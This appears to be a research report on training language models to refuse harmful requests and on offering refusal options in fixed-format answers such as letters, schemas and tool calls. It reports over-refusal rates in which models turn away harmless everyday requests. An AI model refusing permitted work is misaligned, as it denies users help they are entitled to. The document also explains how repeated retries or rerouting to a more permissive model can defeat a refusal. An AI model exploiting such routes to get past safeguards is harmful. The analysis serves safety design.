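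After PreSafe training, six models refused 93% to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 33% to 74% before. They also refused 7.0% to 13.8% of 500 harmless requests, compared with 4.0% to 16.8% before training. This rate rose in four models and fell in two. Models trained with R2D, a rival method that trains models to reason about safety, refused 37% to 72% of the same harmless requests. PreSafe's rates are lower, but refusing one in ten is still a substantial drawback because the requests came from a set of everyday instructions.

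The researchers also fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model without the early safety signal. On ordinary harmful requests, fine-tuning alone reduced attack success from 66.0% to 11.2%, and adding the signal reduced it to 5.4%. On adversarial prompts, fine-tuning alone reduced it only from 64.4% to 53.6%, while adding the signal reduced it to 18.8%. The signal therefore seems to matter most when a harmful request is disguised.

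PreSafe might suit one-letter answers, because it changes how the model represents a request before the model writes anything. But it only trains refusals written in words, so the model might still be unlikely to choose E, the option for declining.

### Which designs have been tested on fixed-format answers

There is little evidence on ways to let a model decline when it must answer with a letter. *When Choices Become Risks* offered a refusal letter, and the BBQ bias test offered a cautious "unknown" option, but the tests of A2D's end-of-text refusal signal used answers with room for at least 64 tokens. Nobody appears to have run the same harmful requests with and without reasoning, and with and without a refusal option, in all four combinations.

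Researchers have tested tool calls more directly, both by letting the model make no call and, in work by Pan and colleagues, by having it judge the request first. A dedicated tool for declining is only a proposal here.

The safety tests of *ShallowDefend* and PreSafe used free-text replies, so their benefit for a letter, score or filled-in form is an inference. The benefit of placing a reasoning field before a letter is also an inference. OpenAI and Anthropic document separate refusal channels, but the documentation doesn't show whether a model that refuses the burglar in prose would refuse as often under a schema.

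### Costs

A refusal option can turn away many more harmless users than harmful ones. Suppose a service answers 100,000 questions about locks, and 100 come from burglars. If adding a refusal option, E, makes the model decline 90 more of the burglars and 1% more of everyone else, it also turns away 999 harmless users. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a one-letter answer does.

A decline value also brings back the choice between complying and refusing that OpenAI dropped in its training for GPT-5. When choosing among five letters, the model can only name a tool or decline, whereas in prose it could explain in general terms how locks work without helping with the break-in. Adding a short text field beside the letter would allow some partial answers like this, but it would make the output longer.

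Reasoning adds delay and expense. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, 500 tokens of reasoning take five seconds, while a 30-token assessment takes 0.3. Labeling a million messages with one letter each would take about a million output tokens without reasoning and about 500 million with the longer reasoning. Changing the schema adds a smaller delay, because Anthropic compiles a new schema on its first use and keeps the result for 24 hours after the last use.

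More complex schemas can fail outright. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google extracted data from 35 documents. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37% when the companies' own software enforced the schema. One résumé schema produced 26 valid outputs without enforcement and none with it, because all three companies' services rejected it. These schemas were far more complex than a set of five letters, but a large schema could run into problems if it included separate forms for declining.

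Without enforcement, 41 of the 103 failures were empty responses, nearly half of them on the largest schema. The task was data extraction, so Ferguson and colleagues treat these as technical failures. A program that counted every empty response as a refusal would therefore misclassify failures caused by overload.

Refusals can also disrupt software that expects a valid label every time. Anthropic's API returns a refusal with the same status code as a successful answer, so a monitor that counts only errors won't count it. A filter block in the Gemini API arrives as an error, so a program might treat it as a temporary fault and retry the request.

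Retrying can undo the refusal. If the model declines the burglar 90% of the time and the software sends the request up to ten times, stopping when it gets a tool, the chance that he gets one is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Anthropic recommends sending refused requests to a different Claude model, which could help a homeowner whom the first model wrongly refused. It could also give the burglar his letter if the second model is more permissive. The software therefore needs a rule for when to accept "declined" as the final answer.
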